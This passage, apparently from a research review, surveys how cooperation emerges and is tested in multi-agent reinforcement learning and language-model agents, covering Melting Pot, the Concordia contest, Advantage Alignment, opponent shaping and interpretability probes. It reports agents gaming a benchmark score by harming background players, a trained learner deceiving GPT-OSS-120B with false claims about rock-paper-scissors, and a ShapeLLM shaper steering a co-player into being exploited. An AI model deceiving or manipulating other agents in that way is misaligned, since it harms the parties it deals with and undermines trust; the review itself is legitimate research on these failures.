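The slow learners resemble the fixed reciprocators that Anastassacos and colleagues added to their populations, except that nobody had to design them. But the simulations start with strategies spread evenly over all possible values, so about one agent in eight begins with $k$ above one half. Neural networks usually start training with $k$ near zero, so slow learners would have little reciprocity to preserve.

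## Does learned cooperation hold with unfamiliar partners and in language-model agents?

Most of the agents described so far cooperated with partners they had trained with. This is weak evidence of how they would treat unfamiliar partners, because different policies can look the same in self-play. Two unconditional cooperators do as well together as two tit-for-tat players, but only a tit-for-tat player stops cooperating with a defector.

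Agents that train together can also come to depend on each other's habits. For example, two of them may always clean the river while the rest eat, or all may treat the label 0 as a sign of good standing. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that researchers who never test for this may think their agents are improving when the agents are only overfitting to one another.

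### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. Researchers train a group of agents in a game by any method, then fix the agents' weights and put some of them, the *focal* players, into the same game with a *background population* they have never met. The original suite had 21 games for 2 to 16 players, and more than 80 test scenarios.

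The team made the background players by rewarding them for particular behaviours and chaining these behaviours with simple rules. In Clean Up, a seven-player version of Cleanup, one background player cleans the river only while others are cleaning.

In *resident* mode, the focal players outnumber the background players, which tests whether they still cooperate alongside a few unfamiliar players. In *visitor* mode, the focal players are the minority and must fit in with how the others play. A third mode fills every place with copies of one policy, which reveals agents that have specialised. In one game about chemical reactions, a group did well in training and in other tests, but copies of a single member did poorly because each member had learned to rely on the others to do a different job.

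The main score is the focal players' average return. The usual payoff table shows what this rewards. Suppose players meet in random pairs, and a share $d$ of each focal player's partners come from the background population:

| Focal players | Background always defects | Background always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $1 - 2d$ | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | $2d$ |
| Reciprocate | about $1 - d$ | 1 |

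In both columns, unconditional cooperators outscore unconditional defectors when $d$ is below one half, which roughly corresponds to resident mode, and score lower than defectors in visitor mode. Reciprocators always score at least as high as unconditional cooperators. But defectors score highest when visiting a cooperative population, so the score can reward exploitation.

### How selfish and prosocial agents compared

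Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms. Each algorithm had a selfish version and, except in zero-sum games, a prosocial version that maximised the group's average reward (the social reward with $w = 1$).

Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. In grid-world versions of Stag Hunt and another coordination game, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms matched their selfish counterparts during training but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had met only cooperators, so they had learned only to cooperate, and defectors could exploit them.

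Clean Up gave the opposite result, with only prosocial agents learning to play significantly better than at random. Even selfish agents trained directly on the test scenarios did poorly. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will need to adjust the balance between selfishness and prosociality to the situation.

The ranking also depends on whose returns are counted. Background players earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents, but the main score leaves out this advantage. The advantage is important if the background players stand in for the people a deployed agent would meet.

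The comparison covers only one social reward, which suffers from the credit assignment problem. Inequity aversion or a reputation signal might do better. The comparison also omits opponent shaping, though Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method, got its high score in the seven-player harvesting game from the same kind of resident-mode test.

### What won the Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 public contest on four of the games: Clean Up, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, a game about sharing territory, and a 16-player game about choosing which berries to plant. Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios. In the final, agents from 23 teams played 51 scenarios that the teams had not been able to inspect, and 8 teams beat the best earlier method.

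The winner did not use learning. It had a separate set of hand-written rules for each game, for telling focal players from background players, finding routes and avoiding other players' beams. Some high-ranking teams did use reinforcement learning, with shaped or summed rewards.

Entries often scored highly in ways that hurt the background players, especially entries with hand-written rules. In one video, two focal players eliminate the only background player and then share the territory peacefully. The top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others. In an analysis of eight entries, the contest winner had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma.

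Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the ranking measured only how well the focal players did for themselves. They acknowledge that using several measures of welfare would have discouraged the antisocial strategies, and that ranking teams game by game would have prevented teams from winning on the basis of a few games.

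Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to require, then used a statistical model to infer each entry's level of each ability from where it succeeded and failed. They estimated that some low-scoring entries were more cooperative than higher-scoring ones. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability. These estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues want to refine, but they are consistent with the videos and the background players' returns.

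Testing agents with unfamiliar partners can reveal which ones cooperate only with their own group, but the test's designers still have to penalise agents that exploit those partners.

### From grid worlds to language

Some of the same organisers ran a successor contest for agents built on large language models, which choose their actions by generating text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five settings, which include haggling, choosing a pub with friends and organising workers for collective action. Another language model acted as game master and determined the outcome of each action an agent attempted. Entrants supplied only the program around the agent's model, such as its memory and instructions, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model.

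The contest kept the resident and visitor modes. To avoid rewarding exploitation, the organisers chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its own goal only by finding mutual gains. Some agents negotiated with moderate success but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The agents were built on models from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Other researchers fine-tune the model, which means training it further, instead of changing what surrounds it as the entrants did. Both social rewards and opponent shaping carry over to fine-tuning.

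### Moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a small language model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two traditions in ethics. The *utilitarian* reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The *deontological* reward ignores payoffs and penalises breaking a rule:

$$R_{\text{deont}} = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if the agent defects after its co-player cooperated} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

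where $\xi$ is the size of the penalty.

These rewards favour cooperation under different conditions. With the usual payoff table, the utilitarian reward is 1 higher for cooperating, whatever the co-player does. The deontological reward by itself favours neither action after the co-player has defected. If a designer added it to the game's own payoffs, with $\xi$ above 1, even a short-sighted agent would cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection. This is tit-for-tat except for the opening move, and the agent needs no model of how its co-player learns.

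Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on the game's payoffs until it played selfishly, then switched to moral rewards and found that it could unlearn its selfish strategy. Some strategies learned in the prisoner's dilemma carried over to other matrix games.

This transfer is encouraging for designers who cannot train a model on every game it will face, but handling a new game is different from handling a new partner. A model that has learned to maximise the sum of payoffs may do so in many games and still be exploited in all of them.

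### Standard training makes language models greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested whether language models' extensive knowledge of human cooperation keeps them from learning to defect in the way small networks do. They fine-tuned several open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, pairing each with itself and rewarding each player for its own return. The algorithm, a multi-agent form of GRPO, compares each game's return with the average from other games that started with the same random events.

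In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the researchers relabelled the moves A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. All the models began by earning more than mutual defection pays, and all drifted down to it. The same greedy play emerged in two negotiation games, one of which, *Trust-and-Split*, requires conversation. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1.
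2. Each player sends one message, which may be a lie.
3. Both players propose how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to what they asked for.
4. The game reveals both hands and both proposals before the next round.

Both players do best over time if they tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes every coin. Each then averages 50 per round, because each has the winning hand half the time. Two players who always ask for all ten coins average $(50 + 5)/2 = 27.5$. If only one player always asks for all ten and the other cooperates honestly, the greedy player should average 52.5 and the cooperator 25.

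Trust-and-Split is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2.5 and raises its co-player's by 25. Because the gain is ten times the loss, a patient player would benefit from cooperating even if its co-player's reciprocity, $k$, were only slightly above 0.1. The models still became greedy, which suggests that their proposals depended very little on how their partner had just behaved.

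### Advantage Alignment in language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 with Advantage Alignment, whose added term favours actions that help the co-player when the game has gone well for the agent itself. In half the training games, the agent played against an earlier version of itself, so that it met some variety. For comparison, they trained greedy agents on their own reward and cooperators on the sum of both rewards. These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split to the agent in each row:

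| | Against summed-reward cooperator | Against greedy agent | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summed-reward cooperator** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| **Greedy agent** | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

The cooperators did almost perfectly with each other, but a greedy partner reduced their reward to 17.5. The greedy partner earned less than 1 more than cooperators earn together. A greedy agent earned less against Advantage Alignment than a cooperator did (30.0 compared with 37.1). The Advantage Alignment agent earned only 1.3 less against the greedy agent than it would have by being greedy in return.

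The team also trained new, selfish learners against fixed agents. A learner facing an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, as selfish learners had done against Lerer and Peysakhovich's hand-written reciprocator. A learner facing GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, learned to exploit it within about 50 training steps, partly by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, though it was running at its lowest reasoning setting. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, had a similar result. General capability and a cooperative manner did not protect either model from exploitation, though stronger models may be harder to fool.

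Simply instructing a model to play tit-for-tat produced roughly the right behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, but not robust cooperation in the negotiation games. Without the alignment term, the agents returned to greedy play in all three games, even when they still trained against their earlier versions. Varied partners were therefore not enough to produce cooperation here, although Weis and colleagues' agents had learned to cooperate without that term. Earlier versions of one agent probably vary much less than randomly drawn strategies.

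Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. If these earned 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46, so the table understates the method's results when it works and does not show how often it fails. With the same settings, all three runs using Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text.

The table also gives little evidence of how well separately trained Advantage Alignment agents would do together. The researchers always paired agents from runs with the same random seed, so the 41.6 is the score of an agent playing with itself. The results with greedy agents and new learners are better evidence of robustness because those partners were unfamiliar.

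### Steering another language model's learning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts the meta-game approach instead. Its method, ShapeLLM, replaces Shaper's recurrent memory with text. Before each move, the shaper receives the result of the last round and the number of times each outcome has occurred since the trial began. A trial corresponds to a meta-episode and consists of five games of 20 rounds. The co-player is an ordinary PPO learner, and both players use the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2.

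In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, each earning 1 per round. A shaper earned 3.96 and its co-player 0.10, much less than the co-player could have secured by always defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The co-player probably failed to recover because an agent that almost always cooperates rarely discovers what defecting would earn. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not lead it to exploit its co-player in this way, so the longer objective was also necessary.

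Shaping also led to cooperation, but in games where the shaper benefited from it. In Stag Hunt, pairs without a shaper ended up hunting hare in 90% of runs and earned 1.30 on average, while a shaper and its co-player earned 3.96 each.

The other test was a "cooperative" prisoner's dilemma. Garcia Segura and colleagues left the co-player's payoffs unchanged but raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it was the highest the shaper could get. Both players then cooperated, earning 5.88 and 2.86. This is good evidence that a shaper can teach cooperation to a co-player that still has an incentive to defect. But it doesn't show that a shaper with ordinary payoffs would do so, and in the unaltered game the shaper exploited its co-player.

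The altered payoffs combine shaping with a social reward, and the outcome depends on the form of that reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperates while its co-player defects. A shaper with this reward prefers to cooperate even with a defector, so it has no reason to withhold cooperation. Under the reward they used, defection is still the better reply to defection, so the co-player can lose the shaper's cooperation by defecting.

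The researchers also varied how cooperative the co-player was at the start, from about 25% to 75%, and the shaper exploited it every time. However, they trained a new shaper for each co-player. The training procedure is therefore robust to different partners, but the researchers did not test whether one trained shaper would succeed with a partner it had never met.

### Shaping with more than two agents

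The language-model experiments all involve two players. The climate-investment study by Duque and colleagues tests Advantage Alignment in larger groups, using ordinary networks in a simulation called InvestESG. Companies decide each year how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. By default there are five companies and three investors, and a run covers 100 years. The yearly chance of each kind of harmful event is

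$$P_t = \frac{\mu t}{1 + \lambda U_t} + P_0,$$

where $U_t$ is everything the companies have spent on mitigation so far, $\lambda$ is how effective that spending is, $\mu$ sets how fast the risk grows, and $P_0$ is the initial risk.

Whether this is a social dilemma depends on $\lambda$. Suppose that spending 1 saves each of five companies an amount $s$. Mitigation is a dilemma when $s is between 0.2 and 1, because the group gains if $s$ is above 0.2 but the company that pays gains only if $s$ is above 1. Duque and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simplified simulator. They found that even a huge incentive to care about the environment hardly changed the outcome with the original settings, so they made mitigation 70 times as effective to create a dilemma.

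In the altered simulation, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, with or without environmental incentives, and spread investment more evenly among companies. It also kept working as the group grew to ten agents. PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards failed to find the best outcome with more than two companies and two investors, probably because credit assignment is harder in larger groups.

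The selfish PPO agents spent more on mitigation than the Advantage Alignment agents for the same final climate risk, although selfish agents in a free-rider problem would be expected to spend too little. Advantage Alignment's gain here seems to have come largely from better timing and from sharing the cost, so the study is stronger evidence about coordination in groups than about overcoming the temptation to free-ride.

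Duque and colleagues also offer an explanation for the method's success that brings the two approaches closer together. Let $b$ be the average of the formula's record of how the game has gone for the agent. With several co-players, the formula then contains the term

$$\beta\gamma b \sum_{j \neq i} A^j_t,$$

which is a social reward with weight $\beta\gamma b$. With perfect value estimates, $b$ would be zero. But while agents are improving, their estimates lag behind, results keep turning out better than expected, and $b$ is positive. So early in training the agent values the others' gains, and this bias fades as its estimates catch up. If this is right, some of the cooperation attributed to shaping begins as temporary benevolence.

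All the companies shared one network and all the investors shared another, so the ten agents used two policies that had trained together. PPO agents did better with separate networks, and Duque and colleagues compared each method in its better version, but the wealth results do not test how either method would perform with unfamiliar partners.

### Exploitability, group size and information

| | Summed rewards | Advantage Alignment | ShapeLLM |
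|---|---|---|---|
| **With a selfish partner** | Keeps cooperating and loses heavily | Loses slightly, then defects | Exploits a partner that is learning |
| **Largest group** | 16 in Melting Pot, but failed above 4 in the climate simulation | 10 in the climate simulation, 2 with language models | 2 |
| **Needed in training** | Everyone's rewards | Everyone's advantages | Past moves, and a co-player that learns during each trial |
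| **Needed in play** | The agent's own observations | The agent's own observations | Past moves |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment are clearly less exploitable than agents trained on summed rewards. Trust-and-Split gives the cleanest comparison, because both methods started from the same language model and faced the same greedy agents. The weakness is specific to unconditional social rewards. A reward like the deontological one, which stops encouraging cooperation once the co-player has defected, could close much of the gap while needing less information, because it depends only on the two players' moves. Its effect is harder to predict in games where cooperation is not a single move, since someone would have to define what counts as breaking the rule.

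Neither summed rewards nor Advantage Alignment is generally better in large groups. Training on summed rewards allowed seven players to learn Clean Up, where selfish training had failed, but it failed with six agents in the climate simulation. Advantage Alignment worked with ten agents in that simulation, although it cannot single out a defector in a group.

A developer that trains its agents in a simulator can read every player's reward, so the information needed in training is a smaller obstacle. Two companies that train separately would not normally share their agents' rewards, so each would have to simulate the other's agents and would again face the problem of unfamiliar partners. Two reciprocating agents may also disagree about what counts as a defection, as copies of the grim-trigger strategy did in the Coin Game. Language models trained separately could just as easily mistake an unusual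 but fair proposal for a greedy one, and the experiments with Advantage Alignment have not yet paired such models.

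## Does cooperative behaviour show that an agent understands the strategic situation?

Tests with unfamiliar partners show how an agent behaves but not what produces the behaviour. An agent may cooperate because it has worked out how its co-player will respond, or because training left it with a habit that happens to suit the game. To tell these apart, one needs a definition of strategic understanding that experiments can check. The following four conditions are in rising order of demand:

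- *Response*: the agent's behaviour depends on what its co-player did.
- *Information*: the agent's internal state carries information about the co-player's policy or aims.
- *Use*: that information causes the agent's choices.
- *Adaptation*: the agent adjusts sensibly when the payoffs or the co-players change.

Neuroscientists order models of human learning in a similar way. *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others* describes a range of models. The simplest learn only from reward, the next also represent the other person's strategy, and the last also represent the learner's own influence on that strategy.

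### Measuring response and information

To measure how an agent with a memory-one policy responds to its co-player, it is enough to record how often the agent cooperates after each outcome of the last round. The experimenter should choose the co-player's moves during this measurement, because two learners' moves can be correlated even when neither can respond to the other. This happened with Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless learners, which switched between cooperation and defection together.

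Researchers look for information inside a network by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the co-player from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce). Matiisen, Labash and colleagues did this in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), using three agents that had to cover three landmarks, one each. A probe on the first hidden layer of one agent's network predicted which landmark another agent would end up covering with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. A probe on the agent's raw observations was less accurate. The observations contain all the same information, so the network had made the other agents' targets easier to extract.

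The same paper shows that agents can cooperate successfully through habits that can fail with new partners. Agents trained in the standard way had each come to favour one landmark, and in one run the third agent took landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes. Matiisen and colleagues then paired this agent with two scripted agents that each went to a fixed landmark. The group covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was left free, but in only 5% when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was free.

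The 50–70% comes from a different set of agents, whose order the researchers shuffled in every episode to prevent such favourites from forming. With the standard agents, a probe could score well by always guessing the favourite. The shuffled agents did about as well with the scripted partners as with each other, so these results don't show that agents can represent others' aims and still fail to act on them. The agents also all shared one reward, so none had to judge whether a co-player would exploit it.

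### From information to use

A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the agent's choice changes.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tried both methods on the language model Llama-3-8B in the prisoner's dilemma. Their probe identified the co-player's past behaviour with 100% accuracy at every layer. They point out that this was easy because the co-player in each prompt had made the same move in every round. The probe only had to recover what was written in the prompt, rather than infer a policy from mixed evidence.

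They then switched off the five attention heads that attended most to the co-player's past moves. An attention head is a component that carries information from one part of the text to another. The model's probability of cooperating changed by 0.041, compared with 0.220 when they switched off every head in one layer as a check on the method. So these heads, at least, contributed little to the model's choice.

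In a different intervention, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction in the model's activations, a weighted combination of units, and held its value fixed at one layer. As they raised this value, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.925. They call this the causal core of their paper, and it is good evidence that the direction can control the choice. But it isn't evidence of use in the sense defined above, because nothing ties the direction to what the model has inferred about its co-player. A direction that only encodes "choose the word Cooperate" in this game would produce the same result. When they repeated the search on new prompts, they also found a nearly perpendicular direction that had little effect when held fixed.

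They also claim that the activations of three models predict how much each model cooperates when it reasons step by step. Their own figures contradict this. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had the highest internal reading for cooperation, 0.821, but defected in almost every round when it reasoned.

Much of the other work on steering has the same limit. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) alters the personality of a language model that plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steers strategic behaviour through activations. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) searches for the steering strength that moves a model's switching point in an ultimatum game to a chosen target. These interventions act on the player's own dispositions. To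 test whether a network uses its representation of the other player, an experimenter would have to change that representation and leave the rest of the network alone.

### Changing the game

An adaptive agent should change its behaviour when the incentives change, but not when only the description of the situation changes. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* lists both among its design objectives for language-model agents, as "incentive sensitivity" and stability across prompts.

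Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves and against each other. When they played the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which defects, both sides ended up defecting. The larger models' behaviour therefore depended on what the co-player did, and by that measure they appeared to reciprocate competently.

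The researchers then doubled every payoff and added 1. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so behaviour should stay the same, and the models kept cooperating. But when the researchers renamed the actions Circle and Square, average cooperation in the larger models fell to between 36% and 52%. In six randomly generated dilemmas with these neutral names, it was between 0% and 39%. A player that works from the payoffs shouldn't change its behaviour because of a new label, even though defection is not a mistake in itself.

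The models did not solve the neutral games correctly either. Across all 48 generated games, the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, came close to an equilibrium in 42%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama in none. All four models date from 2024 and had to answer without reasoning first in these tests, so newer models that reason may well do better.

### Three agents, four conditions

Three agents from earlier sections make a useful contrast. The first is a memoryless learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma because its reward heavily weights its co-player's payoff. The second is Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learner after it has learned Pavlov. The third is Weis and colleagues' sequence model, which has to infer from play what kind of co-player it faces.

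| | Prosocial weight, no memory | Q-learner playing Pavlov | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Response** | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| **Information** | Fails | Only the co-player's last move | Likely from behaviour, but not probed |
| **Use** | Nothing to use | Passes for the last move | Not tested by intervention |
| **Adaptation to co-players** | Fails | Poor | Passes for fixed memory-one strategies |
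| **Adaptation to payoffs** | Fails without retraining | Fails without retraining | Not tested |

In the matrix game, the prosocial learner's policy is a single probability of cooperating, so it contains no representation of other agents for a probe to find. A prosocial agent in Cleanup, however, has a network that takes in what others are doing and could carry a good deal of information about them.

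No probe is needed for the Q-learner because anyone can read its table. Changing the co-player's recorded move from cooperate to defect changes the learner's choice, so the learner certainly uses that information. But it has only that one move, so even after fifty rounds against a constant defector, it has no record from which to conclude that the defection will continue.

The sequence model is the most interesting case because its behaviour suggests much more about its internals than anyone has measured. Within an episode, it finds a good reply to many different strategies, which is hard to do without some internal estimate of the co-player. The identity ablation, in which agents told about their co-players learned to defect, doesn't show whether the trained model uses such an estimate, because it changed the training conditions. Testing that requires changing the activations of an agent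 that has already learned.

The missing experiments look feasible. Each fixed strategy consists of five known probabilities, so an experimenter could train a probe to recover them from the network's 128 hidden units after, for example, ten rounds. To show that the network represents the opponent's strategy, the probe should outperform one given only the last few moves. The experimenter could then copy the relevant part of the activations from a game against a reciprocator into a game against a defector. If the agent began to cooperate, that would suggest it uses this representation to choose its moves.

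Agents trained with PPI, the predictive method of Weis and colleagues, allow a further check. The agents' network also predicts the co-player's next move, so the copied activations should change that prediction too. If they changed only the agent's own action, their effect would resemble that of the Llama direction.

PPI also comes close to training directly for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want. The network's loss rises when it assigns a low probability to the co-player's actual move, so training rewards accurate predictions of moves. Probes would again be needed to tell whether the network makes these predictions by representing anything like the co-player's aims.

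### When cooperating hurts both players

Suppose that a cooperative move still costs the player 1, but now takes 2 from the co-player instead of giving it 2:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −3, −3 | −1, −2 |
| **Player defects** | −2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game is no longer a dilemma, since both selfish and altruistic players should stop cooperating. What would each of the three agents do if it were put in this game after its usual training, with no chance to learn?

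The prosocial learner keeps cooperating, even though cooperating now lowers its reward by $1 + 2w$, where $w$ is the weight on the co-player's payoff. Its policy contains no representation of the reward that produced it, so only further learning would make the policy match the reward again.

Two Pavlov players also keep cooperating and lose 3 each per round. Their error correction makes things worse, because after any accident it returns them to mutual cooperation, the most harmful outcome in the table. The learned policy responds to moves and not to payoffs, although the name win-stay, lose-shift suggests that it detects losses.

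If learning resumed, the Q-learner would soon start to change. In the earlier worked example, its estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation approached 9, while its estimate for defecting stopped just below 7. With the new payoffs and the same learning rate, the estimate for cooperating falls below the estimate for defecting after four rounds.

We can only predict how the sequence model would respond to changed payoffs. It would probably continue as before, because the payoffs never varied in training and it had no reason to learn to detect a change. A PPI agent simulates the future using rewards learned from the old game, so its simulations are not a reliable safeguard.

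Even perfect simulations would barely change the agent's choices. The agent looks 15 rounds ahead, and the payoffs in a round differ by at most 3, so the estimated returns of two actions can differ by at most 45. With $\beta = 0.01$, this difference changes the odds of choosing an action by a factor of at most $e^{0.45} \approx 1.6$. If the network gives cooperation a probability of 95%, the agent would still cooperate with a probability of at least 92%.

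A language model is different because it can read the new payoffs in its prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the word "Cooperate" strongly affected their models. They did not attach the word to a harmful action, but that would be a revealing test.

### Whose understanding is it?

In the harmful game, the prosocial learner's policy is wrong even though its reward is still right. The designer understood that the co-player's payoff matters and included it in the reward in a way that stays correct when the payoffs change. The agent learned only the behaviour that this reward favoured in one game.

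Designers can also build an understanding of the game into the reward that becomes wrong when the game changes. For example, a short-sighted agent might receive the game's payoffs plus the deontological penalty of Tennant and colleagues, set above 1. In the harmful game, defecting against a co-player that has just cooperated raises the agent's payoff by 1 but incurs the larger penalty. Two such agents that begin by cooperating will keep cooperating, and so keep hurting each other, even after full retraining, because the reward still includes the designer's assumption that cooperating is good.

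The same question arises with hand-written reciprocity. Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT agent punishes for just long enough to make cheating unprofitable. The researchers worked out why punishment of that length deters a co-player. The agent only carries out the calculation, even though its behaviour looks shrewd.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that ideas of intent from law and psychology can apply to agents trained without a model of the world, provided one considers the whole policy and the environment in which the agent learned it. These agents react to states without introspection, like a person acting on impulse. Treating them as having intent may be reasonable for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't help predict what an agent will do in a new game, because the purpose lies in the training process, which has ended.

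Testing an agent in new settings is the natural way to find out how much of its designer's understanding it has acquired, but those settings must differ enough from the training ones. *MoralReason* (2025) criticises Tennant and colleagues for using test games that closely resembled the training game. *Pedagogical Games* reports transfer to more distant settings. A language model fine-tuned with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened after training on iterated public goods games, but not with every kind of training game. The reduction is evidence that the model learned a disposition that carries over to new settings, but it is weaker evidence of strategic understanding, because a model could avoid harm everywhere without considering how anyone will respond.

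### Is a compact rule enough?

One position is that cooperation needs no more understanding than a short conditional rule contains. A co-player's incentive to cooperate depends on how strongly the agent reciprocates, not on whether the agent looks up its reply in a four-entry table or deduces it from a theory of minds. Bertrand and colleagues regard retaliation that is optimal after every history as a "stronger and more strategic form of cooperation" than the kind memoryless learners reach by chance. Their Pavlov players meet that standard with eight numbers.

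Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, defend the opposite position. They accept that simple rules explain how conditional cooperation can arise, but object that each rule applies to only one game. If the number of actions, the payoffs or the order of moves changes, someone has to devise a new rule, whereas people don't need a separate rule for every situation they meet.

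Their alternative, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by its belief that they are the same kind of agent:

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij}\,R_j.$$

Here $R_j$ is player $j$'s payoff, and $B_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ assigns to $j$ having the same utility function as itself. $B_{ij}$ weights the other player's payoff, as the prosocial weight $w$ does, but the agent starts at $B_{ij} = 0.5$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action it sees. If helping lowers the agent's payoff by $c$ and raises the other player's by $b$, the agent helps when $B_{ij} > c/b$.

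When an agent updates its beliefs about another player, it has to account for what that player believed. A fellow Reciprocator would refuse to help a known defector, but refusing to help a cooperator suggests selfishness. To avoid a regress of beliefs about beliefs, each agent assumes that others have drawn the same conclusions as it has from the events they witnessed together.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in games where the costs, benefits and number of options changed every time and the actions had no names. They simulated evolution in populations of ten that also contained selfish players and unconditional altruists. The Reciprocator became the most common type when each pair played at least three games. With nine games per pair, it remained the most common type until nearly 30% of actions were errors. In the ordinary iterated prisoner's dilemma, it also beat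 tit-for-tat, Pavlov and extortion strategies under most settings. The cooperative strategies among these broke down when errors exceeded 10%.

In the harmful game above, the Reciprocator would stop cooperating immediately, because cooperating changes its utility by $-1 - 2B_{ij}$, which is negative whatever it believes. It meets all four conditions, and it passes the test of use by construction because its belief is part of the formula for its choice.

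This is strong evidence that a model of the co-player lets cooperation carry over between games, but weaker evidence that the model produces the cooperation. The designers wrote concern for similar agents into the utility function and supplied the list of types the agent chooses between. The altruists had the concern but did not infer their co-players' types, and selfish players outcompeted them in short games and in noisy ones. The fairest comparison would have been with a selfish agent that inferred its co-player's type and planned several games ahead, but no competitor made such inferences without also having the concern. A selfish agent of this kind might have cooperated for its own benefit.

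The two positions partly concern different situations. In a fixed game with few errors, a compact rule can sustain cooperation as well as a model can, even if it is a habit. When the payoffs vary, the rule's success depends on whether the new game resembles the old one.

A useful model might still be quite shallow. In experiments, people reason only a few steps deep about what others think. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) ask in *Theory of Mind* whether evolution could have favoured this limit. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) simulated the Centipede Game in *Evolution of a theory of mind*. In this game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let the stakes grow. Strategies based on reasoning a limited number of steps ahead evolved and flourished, provided the players sometimes made reasoning mistakes.
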